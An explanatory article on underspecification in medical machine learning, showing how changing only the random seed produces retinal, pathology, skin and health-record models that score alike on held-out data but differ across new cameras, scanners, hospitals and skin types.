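# How the Random Seed Changes the Behavior of Medical Imaging and Health-Record Models Across Cameras, Skin Types and Patient Groups

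## How one training recipe produces different models

A medical prediction model is a computer program that takes data about a patient, such as a photograph of the retina or a series of blood tests, and returns a score for how likely some condition is. Developers train it on past cases with known outcomes, using a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its scores fit those outcomes. The procedure involves chance, so two runs with the same data and code can produce different weights. The two models may do equally well in testing and still give different results on a new hospital's patients. Researchers call a training procedure "underspecified" when it allows this.

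*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2020 preprint by Alexander D'Amour and Katherine Heller of Google Research and 38 co-authors, popularized the term. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a revised version under the same title in 2022.

### Pipelines, seeds and scores

A training pipeline is the fixed procedure that produces a model: the data, the network's design, the settings, the code and the final checks. Its random choices depend on a long string of random-looking numbers, which software computes from one starting number called the random seed. The same seed always gives the same string. These numbers set the network's starting weights and the order of the training cases. Changing the seed from 1 to 2 therefore changes the weights and the order, while the patients, the diagnoses and the network's design stay the same.

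Developers of imaging models usually start with a network already trained on other pictures, often everyday photographs, rather than with entirely random weights. They then train it further on medical images, which is called fine-tuning. The seed has less effect on a fine-tuned model, but still a considerable one. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, fine-tuned 1,500 networks on abdominal CT scans, blood-cell images, breast ultrasounds, X-rays and optical coherence tomography scans. The networks were trained in groups of 50, and those within a group differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In one breast-ultrasound group, accuracy varied by up to 16%.

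Developers set some cases aside at random before training and test the finished model on them. This held-out test can detect a model that has merely memorized its training cases. However, the set-aside cases come from the same clinics, cameras and years as the training cases, so the result estimates the model's performance only for patients seen under those conditions.

Medical papers usually report the held-out result as an AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 20 percentage points to every patient's predicted risk doesn't change it. But a clinic acts on a decision threshold, the score above which the output triggers a referral or an alert, and the added points can push many more patients over it. They also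 spoil calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to have the condition.

A model can rank cases almost as well as before and still make many more wrong decisions. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma-detection network approved in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, drew on the skin with a violet surgical marker, and photographed them again. With the markings, the AUC, which measures how well the network ranks melanomas above harmless moles, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. But the share of harmless moles that the network correctly cleared fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, raising the number of false alarms from 17 to 58.

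Calibration can also shift with the seed. *MVC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical models that work with both images and text, compared three seeds per model and found that calibration error was steady for some base networks but varied much more for others. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the ranking of networks is less certain than the finding that they differ.

### The near-optimal set

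Write f for a model, X for a patient's inputs and Y for the outcome. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong the score f(X) is. The expected loss,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

is the average of that number over the training distribution, the population of cases from which the training data came. Training searches, among all the models that the design can express, for one with a low R(f). Since nobody can compute R(f) exactly, the search uses the finite training sample, and the held-out test checks the result.

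Let R(f) be the expected loss of a model f, and let r be the lowest expected loss that any model of the design can reach. The near-optimal set contains the models that the pipeline could return and for which R(f) ≤ r + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. A pipeline is underspecified when this set contains many models that perform equally well on held-out cases but behave differently elsewhere. The training data don't favor any of these models over the others, so arbitrary details determine which one the pipeline returns. D'Amour and Heller (2021) list the seed, the order of the data and the hardware among these details in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*.

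Statisticians knew about this phenomenon long before deep learning. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces it to a 1989 text by McCullagh and Nelder and a 2001 paper by Leo Breiman. Much of the current literature calls the set of near-optimal models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Definitions of the set differ slightly. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), for example, it contains every model whose error on a test sample is within ε of a chosen reference model's, and the right ε depends on the application.

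Lockfisch and colleagues used a statistical test to set the tolerance for differences in accuracy. They took the most accurate network in each group of 50 and calculated how far accuracy would have to fall before the test could reject equal error rates. Of the 1,000 networks in their main comparison, all but two fell inside that margin. However, a small enough test set will make good and mediocre models look equal, so "equal held-out performance" means only that the test used did not detect a difference. A 16% gap in accuracy would matter to patients if it were real.

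Typical gaps are smaller. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected between-seed standard deviations from earlier medical imaging studies and found values from 0.002 to 0.024 for the AUC or Dice score (a measure of how well a computed outline overlaps the true one). All of those studies had fewer than 200 test cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect the overall spread to shrink on larger test sets, but warn that it may stay substantial within subgroups.

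### A lab value and the hour it was taken

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will get worse in the next two days, using two inputs. The first is a blood test, coded +1 if abnormal and −1 if normal. The second is the hour of the blood draw, coded +1 for an unusual hour and −1 for the routine early-morning collection. In real hospitals, abnormal results and unusual hours tend to occur together. Staff collect routine samples early so that results are ready for morning rounds, as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains, while a patient with worrying signs may have a test at any time. The hour of a test can predict death better than its result does.

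The model multiplies the lab input by a weight w₁ and the hour input by a weight w₂, adds the results, and predicts deterioration when the sum is positive. The two inputs agree for 980 of the 1,000 training patients, and their shared prediction is right for 931 of those 980. The inputs conflict for the other 20 patients, and each input is right for 10 of them.

Model A gives the lab value a weight of 0.7 and the hour a weight of 0.2, and Model B reverses these weights. When the inputs agree, both models compute 0.9 or −0.9, so they give the same answer and make the same 49 errors. When the inputs conflict, A's answer follows the lab value and B's follows the hour, and each is wrong ten times. Each model makes 59 errors in total, and their average squared errors are also equal. They should score about the same on a held-out test at the same hospital, apart from sampling variation.

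Then the hospital changes its schedule for drawing blood. Suppose the lab value keeps its meaning and is right for 95% of patients at any hour.

| Setting (1,000 patients) | Patients whose inputs conflict | Errors of model A | Errors of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 20 | 59 | 59 |
| Some blood draws move to new hours | 100 | 50 | 140 |
| The hour no longer tracks illness | 500 | 50 | 500 |

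In the last row model B does no better than a coin toss.

The seed sets the starting weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the two inputs were equal for every patient, only the sum w₁ + w₂ would affect the predictions, so no step would change the difference w₁ − w₂. A run that started at (0.5, 0) would finish at (0.7, 0.2), which is model A, while one that started at (0, 0.5) would finish as model B.

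The 20 conflicting patients move the difference between the weights toward zero, but at 1/49 of the speed at which the other 980 move the sum toward its best value. When the sum has covered 99% of the distance to that value, the difference has covered about 9% of the distance to zero. Much longer training would make the weights equal in both models, but developers usually stop when the held-out score levels off, which happens here long before the weights are equal.

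The same thing happens with more inputs. In *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) state that when many sets of weights fit the data perfectly in linear regression, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. Any part of the weights that the data don't determine keeps its initial value, which *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) also derives. For some non-linear models, including shallow neural networks, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved that training ends at a perfect fit that is nearly the closest. Their proof needs conditions on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, and a large clinical network may not meet them. The theorem therefore helps explain how a seed can matter, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

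### When every seed shares the fault

If the hour were instead right for all 20 conflicting patients in training, model A would make 69 errors and model B would make 49. The held-out test would favor B, more data from the same hospital would favor it more strongly, and with enough training any seed would lead to a model that relies on the hour. The 2020 preprint calls this a structural failure because the model that scores best on the training distribution is the wrong one to use. Underspecification involves no such conflict, since a sound model is among the near-optimal ones, though the pipeline may or may not return it. The preprint uses "lack of positivity", a term from causal inference, for data in which some combinations of inputs rarely occur, as with the 20 patients here.

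Surgical ink is the usual example of a structural failure. Doctors mark suspicious lesions before they operate, so melanomas in an archive of photographs may carry ink more often than harmless moles do, and a model that uses the ink will score higher on any held-out test from that archive. It is less certain that this happened with the approved network. The skin-marking study says only that an excess of marked melanomas in the training images "may have" caused the network to associate ink with melanoma. The study tested one finished network and did not retrain it, so another network from the same training recipe might have ignored the ink and still achieved the same score. Cropping the photographs raised the share of harmless moles correctly cleared to 97.2%, well above the 84.1% for moles that had never been marked, which suggests that cropping removed other distractions too.

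In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year prostate cancer survival from the records of 85,432 US patients. Clinicians expect survival to fall, or at least not rise, as cancer stage increases and everything else stays fixed. A neural network and a model built from decision trees broke this rule in different ways, although they had the same training data. The researchers then surveyed clinicians about which inputs should push risk in only one direction, and added the answers to the tree model as constraints. This did not reduce its predictive performance, so the data had not forced the model to break the rule. The study compared model designs and constraints but did not isolate the effect of the seed.

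The right fix depends on which kind of problem the pipeline has. A structural fault requires different data or different inputs, and retraining with a new seed will not help. An underspecified pipeline needs an extra requirement, such as a constraint or a further test, to rule out the unwanted models it can produce.

### Stress tests

Finding those unwanted members requires a stress test, which is an evaluation on a chosen condition that the held-out test does not isolate. The 2020 preprint divides stress tests into three kinds.

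A stratified test splits ordinary test cases by some feature, such as sex or skin type, and scores each group separately. It needs no new data, only a label for the feature, but rare groups may contain very few cases. A shifted test uses cases from another distribution, such as a different hospital or a camera absent from the training data. It is the closest of the three to real use, but also the hardest to interpret, because a new hospital brings different equipment, patients and habits all at once.

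A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on two versions of the same input. One example compares photographs of the same moles with and without ink, and another would change only the hour of the blood test in a patient record. Since everything else stays fixed, any change in the output must come from the alteration. But an edited record may describe a patient who could not exist, and the model's output for that record may be a poor guide to its outputs for real patients.

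According to D'Amour and Heller's summary of the medical experiments in the 2020 preprint, the seed changed how well retinal models performed on a camera absent from training, how well skin models performed within skin-type groups, and how much kidney-injury models relied on hospital routine rather than physiology.

### Detecting underspecification by retraining

For those experiments, the researchers first trained the same pipeline many times, changing only the seed. For fine-tuned models, they varied the seed only at the fine-tuning stage. In a non-medical experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

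Next, researchers confirm that the models score about the same on the held-out test. Without this step the comparison proves little, because a model that does badly everywhere may have come from a failed training run. The 50 ImageNet models passed this check, with practically equivalent accuracy.

The models were then stress-tested, in ImageNet's case on copies of the test photographs with added blur, coarser pixels, or altered contrast or brightness. D'Amour and Heller first measure the spread between models, expressing each model's distance from the group average in units of the held-out standard deviation, so a value of 10 means ten times the usual variation between seeds. On some of the corrupted photographs, the spread was orders of magnitude larger than on the held-out set. This measure needs care when the stress group is much smaller than the held-out set, because a score from few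 cases varies more by chance.

The second check is whether the held-out score predicts the stress score. If models that do slightly better on ordinary cases also do better on the new camera, a developer can pick the top scorer and gain on both. If the two scores are unrelated, picking the top scorer is no better than picking at random for the new camera. Performance on one stress test may also be a poor guide to performance on another. For example, a copy of ResNet-50 that does well on blurred images can do badly on images with altered contrast.

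Last, the researchers ask whether the models differ systematically. Two models could disagree on scattered borderline cases but otherwise behave alike, or one could consistently rely on a cue that the other barely uses, as models A and B do with the hour. The second pattern is more worrying because the errors repeatedly affect the same kind of patient. D'Amour and Heller report such a pattern in language models, whose reliance on associations between gender and occupation varied with the seed.

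In the abstract of their 2020 preprint, D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification common in modern pipelines, "such as those based on deep learning". In the 2022 journal version, they instead called it common in pipelines that validate mainly on held-out data from the training distribution. They also define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model, so the choice of tests is part of the pipeline. Under the later wording, a hospital cannot avoid the problem just by choosing a simpler kind of model, and a developer who adds a good stress test improves the pipeline.

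The protocol probably understates how much near-optimal models can differ, as the 2020 preprint acknowledges. A new seed is about the smallest change anyone can make. Changing the learning rate, network design or sample of patients might produce a model that scores equally well on held-out data but that no change of seed would have produced. Fine-tuning narrows the search further, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights.

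*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compared small sets of models with a near-complete list of about two million decision trees and found that the small sets closely reproduced the disagreement in the full list. In its experiments on employment data, the variety came from changing both the data and the model's parameters, and the number of models mattered much less. The data were tables, not medical images, but this suggests that a developer would learn more from a few runs on resampled patients than from another fifty seeds.

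A pipeline can also be unreliable when the spread between its models is narrow. Fifty models may give similar results on one new camera but different results on an untested one, or their results may be similar because they all respond to the ink.

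## Retinal screening models on an unseen camera

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye (diabetic retinopathy) and make the center of the retina swell (macular edema). Either can blind a patient. Doctors look for both in fundus photographs, color pictures of the retina taken through the pupil. Many clinics have a camera but no eye specialist, so developers have trained models to read the photographs. These clinics use many kinds of camera, and a model will be given photographs from some kinds that were absent from its training data.

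### Ten models and a fifth camera

One of the medical experiments in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* used Inception-V4, an image-recognition network pre-trained on ImageNet. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it to detect diabetic retinopathy and referable macular edema, meaning swelling that warrants a visit to a specialist. The fundus photographs came from EyePACS, a US screening network, and from eye hospitals in India. The team ran the fine-tuning ten times, changing only the random starting weights for that stage.

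The standard test set held 3,712 images from four camera types that also appeared in training. The stress test used 287 images from a fifth type that did not. The ten models' AUCs for detecting retinopathy varied more on the fifth camera type than on the standard set, and more than on most of the four familiar types taken individually.

To allow for the extra noise in scores from only 287 images, the researchers compared the two standard deviations with a z-test, which divides the difference between two estimates by its standard error. They calculated the standard errors with the jackknife, which recalculates a statistic many times, leaving out a little of the data each time. The result was z = 2.47, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007. This is fairly good evidence that the spread widened, because if the true spreads were equal, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would appear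 only about seven times in a thousand.

The size of the differences is much harder to tell, because the published figure gives them only in multiples of the standard deviation on the standard test set. If that standard deviation were 0.001, a model three multiples below average would lose 0.003 of AUC, which no clinic would notice. If it were 0.01, the loss would be 0.03. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

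The experiment also tested only one new camera type, so it cannot show how often new cameras cause problems. People photographed with this fifth type may have differed from the other patients in the clinics they attended or the stage of their disease.

### What a calibration shift does to referrals

A calibration curve plots the share of patients who have the disease at each level of predicted risk. D'Amour and colleagues drew these curves for two of their ten retinal models. The curves were nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the fifth. They took this as a sign that the two models process images in systematically different ways. They showed only one pair, so the result establishes that models can diverge like this but not how typical it is.

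The difference would affect which patients a clinic refers. Suppose 1,000 people have their eyes photographed with a new camera, and the clinic refers anyone whose predicted risk of retinopathy is at least 20%. They fall into four groups, with true disease rates of 2%, 10%, 30% and 80%. A calibrated model predicts exactly those rates. An overestimating model triples everyone's odds (the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease), and an underestimating model cuts everyone's odds to a third.

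| People | With retinopathy | Calibrated prediction | Overestimating model | Underestimating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 25% | 4% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 56% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 92% | 57% |

All three models rank the patients in the same order, so they have the same AUC. At the 20% threshold, however, the calibrated model refers 200 people, including 110 of the 142 with retinopathy. The overestimating model refers 400, including 130 with retinopathy, and the underestimating model refers 100, including 80. A clinic with the overestimating model would therefore refer 300 more people than it would with the underestimating one, and 50 of them would have retinopathy.

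Thresholds do fail on real photographs. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, trained classifiers for nine diagnoses on photographs from two Topcon cameras in Bangladesh. They then froze the models and ran them on REFUGE, a public set of 800 photographs from other equipment, of which 80 show glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. On the Bangladeshi test images, their combined model correctly cleared 93% of eyes without glaucoma. On REFUGE, it detected 95% of the glaucoma cases but cleared only 41% of the other eyes. That is about 424 false alarms among 720 eyes, compared with about 50 at the earlier rate. The two collections may also differ in their patients and in how doctors defined glaucoma, so the change of camera may not explain the whole drop.

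### How a camera could cause the difference

Two cameras pointed at the same eye produce different pictures. The lens and sensor affect color and sharpness, the field of view determines how much of the retina appears, and software compresses the file and adjusts its colors. Scanners that digitize tissue slides cause the same problem in pathology. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) lists optical response, focus, compression and color processing as factors that can change a model's internal representation of a slide even when the slide is unchanged.

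Developers remove some of the differences between cameras' images before training. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained models on EyePACS photographs and tested them on photographs from India, which were taken with different equipment, were noisier and had their own visual artifacts. The team rescaled every retina to a radius of 300 pixels, smoothed the image and trimmed its edge. These steps address size and framing, but they probably leave much of the effect of a camera's color processing and compression.

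Two copies of one model may respond differently to images from a new camera because they rely on different cues, though the 2020 experiment did not trace the cause. A small bleed in the retina is dark red and has a sharp edge. If color and edge both identify bleeds on all four training cameras, the training data give little reason to prefer either cue, just as the lab value and the hour of the blood draw were nearly interchangeable in the hospital example. One fine-tuning run might rely on color and another on edges. A fifth camera with heavier compression would then soften the edges and lower the edge-based model's scores, while the color-based model's scores would change little. If the scores fell by a similar amount for every patient, calibration would shift but the ranking would hardly change.

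This explanation fits the calibration curves, but others would too. For instance, the fifth camera might have been used on older patients, whose cloudy lenses blur the picture on any camera. Photographing the same eyes with both cameras would help settle the question.

### Tissue slides from an unseen hospital

Pathology has a better-measured example. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes a task called Camelyon17, in which a model decides whether the middle of a small image patch contains breast cancer that has spread to a lymph node. The patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation set for choosing settings, and the fifth the 85,054 test patches. The benchmark's developers deliberately made the test hard by picking the hospital whose patches looked the most different.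 They trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, from random weights with ten seeds.

The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the spread between runs in parentheses. It includes two later results on the same task.

| Training method | Training hospitals | Unseen fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, settings chosen on the training hospitals | 98.7 (0.1) | 65.8 (4.9) |
| Whole network, settings chosen on the fourth hospital | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |
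| Final layer only, the rest frozen | not listed | 68.4 (0.1) |
| Noisy Student, with extra unlabeled images | not listed | 86.7 (1.7) |

The top row is one of the clearest cases of underspecification in the literature. Ten networks performed almost identically at the training hospitals, but their scores had a standard deviation of 4.9 points at the fifth hospital. The small-group problem is much less serious here than in the retinal experiment because there are so many test patches, though they come from only ten slides. The held-out test at the training hospitals was easy because its patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches. New patients from those hospitals might have separated the networks' scores a little.

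When the developers chose settings using data from the fourth hospital instead, average accuracy at the fifth rose to 70.3% and the spread grew to 6.4 points. Those networks are weaker evidence of underspecification because they already differed by 5.2 points at the training hospitals, so some runs may have been worse everywhere.

Validation at one outside hospital did not solve the problem. Among runs with the same settings, accuracy varied far more at the fifth hospital than at the fourth, and *WILDS* concludes that the training and validation data cannot be used to pick the good models reliably. Three training methods meant to help predictions carry over between sites did no better, with average accuracies from 59.5% to 68.4% and standard deviations above 7 points. Moving one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set raised average accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to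 82.9%, so the patches were not too hard to classify. But the standard deviation across runs also rose, from 6.3 to 9.8 points.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, froze all but the final layer of one trained network and retrained that layer with six seeds. Accuracy at the fifth hospital stayed close to 68.4%. This is expected because a linear layer on fixed features has one lowest achievable loss, and training moves toward it from any starting point. The variation in the table's top two rows must therefore come largely from the frozen layers.

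The researchers then trained several final layers together, penalizing any two that responded to the same changes in the input. Accuracy at the fifth hospital now varied widely, both above and below the ordinary result. In sets of twelve, the best layer averaged 74.6%, or 81.6% when they also restricted the layers to variations found in real images. The frozen network already contained information that would have helped at the new hospital, but ordinary training did not use it with any seed.

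A developer who knew which layer was best at the fifth hospital could reach 81.6%, but accuracy at the training hospitals did not predict which layer that was. A small labeled sample from the fifth hospital might be enough to identify it. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of that hospital's patches, fewer than 1,000, and accuracy on them had a 99.87% correlation with accuracy on the rest.

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), two methods that learn from unlabeled images raised accuracy at the unseen hospital and reduced the variation between seeds. In Noisy Student, a trained model labels new images and another model trains on those labels. SwAV uses the unlabeled images for pre-training. Both methods need images from the unseen hospital, which a developer may not have before selling the product there. Randomly altering the training images, which requires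 nothing from the new hospital, raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%.

### Scanners and pathology foundation models

Most current pathology systems build on foundation models, large networks pre-trained on huge image collections and then adapted to many tasks. These models still encode where an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them and found that most grouped images more clearly by medical center than by biological class. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested five on specimens digitized by several scanners and found that the images tended to cluster by scanner.

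Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, tested models on a diagnostic task, identifying dividing cells in breast tumors. The slides came from three scanners, and the team held out one scanner at a time. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of flagged cells that are dividing. Three adaptations of one foundation model, H-optimus-0, differed only in their seed and scored from 0.801 to 0.821 on the unseen scanners. Three runs are too few to tell whether that range is wider than it would be on familiar scanners.

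The team also trained small networks, with ten seeds each, to imitate the foundation models. The small networks kept much of the foundation models' ability to rank cells but were less accurate at a fixed threshold. On one unseen scanner, a small network flagged 21% of cells when 35% were dividing, an underestimate like the one in the referral example.

Gao and colleagues corrected this by adding one constant to the small network's log-odds, which multiplies all its predicted odds by the same factor. They chose the constant so that the small network agreed with the large one on unlabeled cells from the new scanner. For one type of small network, F1 rose from 0.725 to 0.762, the same as with a threshold chosen using the new scanner's true labels. About five images were enough to come close to that result. The method depends on the large network being right about how common dividing cells are.

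Training can also make a foundation model disregard the scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) tuned seven models on images of the same tissue from several scanners and stains, with three seeds each. The researchers measured whether an image's nearest neighbors shared its tissue class or its hospital, on an index from 0 to 1. The index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366, and two standard deviations between seeds were at most 0.014. The spread is narrow partly because the researchers used the same index to choose which version of each run to keep. Calibration got worse for several models.

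### Whether larger pre-trained models narrow the spread

Larger pre-trained models usually do better on unfamiliar images, but their copies do not always agree more closely. In the 2020 preprint, D'Amour and colleagues used everyday photographs to compare their 50 copies of ResNet-50 with 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on about 300 million images. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses.

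| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Coarser pixels | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (unusual viewpoints) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test. Accuracy varied less among BiT's copies than among ResNet-50's on coarser pixels, but more on altered contrast and on ObjectNet. Part of the greater variation may be a floor effect, since ResNet-50 was right so rarely on altered contrast that its copies had little room to differ. Two copies of BiT gave different answers on 25% of the ObjectNet photographs and 6% of ordinary photographs, compared with 51% and 16% for two copies of ResNet-50.

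*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a pathology study of identical slides on different scanners, in which calibration shifted while AUC stayed largely stable. In that study, too, neither model size nor pre-training scale reliably predicted robustness.

*FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of retinal models, covering ten fundus datasets. The team froze 16 pre-trained networks and refitted a final layer on each one ten times, resampling the training cases. On average, the AUC moved by between −0.012 and +0.004 from the main result. These small shifts offer limited reassurance, because the Camelyon17 results show how little can vary when only the final layer is retrained. The team also handled each dataset separately, so the refits don't test a layer trained on one camera and used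 on another. Two versions of RETFound, a foundation model trained on retinal images, kept a stable AUC while their accuracy shifted more. That stability means little, because their AUC was 0.50 on every dataset, which is no better than guessing.

Restrepo and colleagues also found that pre-training on eye images did not make networks more robust to an unusual camera. On the one dataset of smartphone photographs, networks pre-trained on general images had an average AUC of 0.754, and those pre-trained on eye images had an average of 0.592. On desktop-camera photographs from the same country, Brazil, the averages were 0.822 and 0.700. The phone dataset has different patients and a different mix of diagnoses, as the team points out, so the drop can't be attributed to the camera alone.

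Sourav and colleagues trained whole retinal networks with three seeds. Adding a specialist network for the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, left accuracy on the Bangladeshi images almost unchanged but raised it by an average of 4.9 percentage points on RFMiD, an outside dataset. The gain appeared with only two of the three seeds, so a team that trained once could have concluded that the specialist network was useless. Sourav and colleagues also fine-tuned RETFound, but with only one seed. Neither of these 2026 studies therefore repeats the 2020 camera experiment by fully fine-tuning a modern retinal foundation model many times and testing the resulting models on an unseen camera.

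## Skin-condition models across skin types

Inflamed skin looks red on pale patients but often purple, brown or gray on dark-skinned patients. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) report in *CAMEO* that most datasets of wounds and skin cancers contain mainly lighter skin, so models miss early disease in darker-skinned patients. These misses barely lower the overall score if the test patients are also mostly light-skinned. Scoring each skin type separately can reveal them, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports such a test of ten models that differed only in their seed.

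### The Fitzpatrick scale

Dermatologists commonly use the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by its color and its reaction to sun. The types range from I, which is very pale, always burns and never tans, to VI, which is dark brown or black and never burns. The numbers only rank the types, so the difference between II and III may not equal the difference between IV and V.

Researchers often have to judge skin type from photographs alone, which don't show how skin reacts to sun. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (Groh, 2021) introduced Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of images from two online atlases. A team assigned the skin types by looking at the images, in which lighting and the disease itself can change the skin's apparent color.

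Other researchers calculate skin tone from the pixels. The usual measure is the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π,

where L is lightness on a scale from 0 to 100 and b measures how yellow the skin is. Larger angles mean lighter skin. A patch with L = 70 and b = 15 has an angle of about 53°, which the usual cut-offs class as light. If a darker exposure lowers L to 60 and leaves b alone, the angle drops to about 34° and the same patient moves into the next class, intermediate. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) compared four published ways of applying this measure to one benchmark and found that they disagreed strongly. A gap between skin tones could therefore appear or vanish because of the labeling method, with no change in the model.

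The measured gap between skin-tone groups also depends on how many groups are used. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) scored the same networks with skin tone divided first into three groups and then into six. For one network, the gap between the best and worst groups in the share of positive cases detected grew from 26.0 to 35.3 percentage points. For another, it grew from 9.9 to 20.4. Splitting groups cannot shrink this gap, because a group's rate lies between the rates of its parts. Smaller groups also have noisier scores, which widens the gap further.

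### Ten models from one pipeline

The skin experiment used a model that Google had developed to identify skin conditions. *Using Deep Learning to Inform Differential Diagnoses of Skin Diseases* (Liu and Bui, 2019) describes the original system, which takes one or more photographs and up to 45 items of medical history and ranks 26 possible conditions. The team developed and tested it on 17,777 cases, mostly referrals from primary care to a remote dermatology service. The system's first-ranked condition matched the dermatologists' diagnosis in 71% of cases, a measure called top-1 accuracy, which ranged from 69% to 72% on skin types II, III and IV. Each of the other types made up less than 5% of the cases, too few for the team to draw conclusions.

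That audit covered one trained system, but D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models for the same task. They used the same network as in their retinal experiment and again varied the random starting point for fine-tuning. They measured top-1 accuracy on the whole test set and within each skin type. Overall accuracy was stable across the models, but accuracy within some skin types varied more, particularly types II and IV.

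To allow for the extra noise in small groups, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the test cases many times and recalculated how much the models differed in each shuffled group. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles in which the models differed at least as much as they did in the real group.

| Skin type | Test cases | Share of test set | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 10.7% | 0.29 |
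| III | 2,619 | about 64% | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | about 3% | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, and only slightly. With four independent tests and no real effect, at least one p-value would be 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. The standard correction for four tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which type IV does not meet. For type II, a random set of 437 cases would often show as much variation. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the data do not support a stronger conclusion. As with the retinal models, the published figure does not show the size of the differences in percentage points.

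The p-value for type V does not rule out a real effect of the seed. The group has only 109 cases, so one extra correct answer raises a model's accuracy by 0.9 points, and the test could easily miss such an effect. The researchers expected this group to be too small for a reliable result. They give no p-values for types I and VI, and only about 110 test cases fell outside the four types in the table. The experiment is therefore least informative about patients with the darkest skin, who are the main reason for running such a test.

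### When an audit covers one model

Even so, D'Amour and colleagues point out that some of the ten models would look less fair than others on this test set, although one pipeline produced them all. A made-up example with the same group sizes shows how this can happen. Model A gets 1,833 of the 2,619 type III cases right (70.0%) and 575 of the 798 type IV cases (72.1%). Model B gets 1,865 type III cases right (71.2%) and 543 type IV cases (68.0%). Both models get 2,408 cases right in total. An auditor would report slightly better results for type IV after testing only A, but results three points worse for type IV after testing only B.

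The gap will persist on new patients if B really handles type IV skin worse, and will probably shrink if it is sampling noise. Neither audit was precise enough to detect a gap of that size. Each report describes only one trained model. Drawing conclusions about the method that produced it would require audits of several more models from the same pipeline, whether or not the first audit found a problem.

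The seed may be one reason published audits disagree. The systematic review *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* found that most studies report marked gaps between patient groups, but one study of skin lesions found no clear trend with skin tone. Differences in patients, labels and group sizes could also explain the disagreement.

Some teams now repeat their fairness measurements. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* reports averages and standard deviations over five starting seeds for skin, X-ray and pathology models. *MultiFair* (2025) reports gaps in sensitivity, the share of diseased patients detected, over six runs with 95% confidence intervals. Its training method had average gaps of 3.10 percentage points by sex and 1.68 by race, while gaps for some competing methods reached 8.4. These averages are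 useful for comparing methods, but a clinic will use one model, whose gap may be larger than the average.

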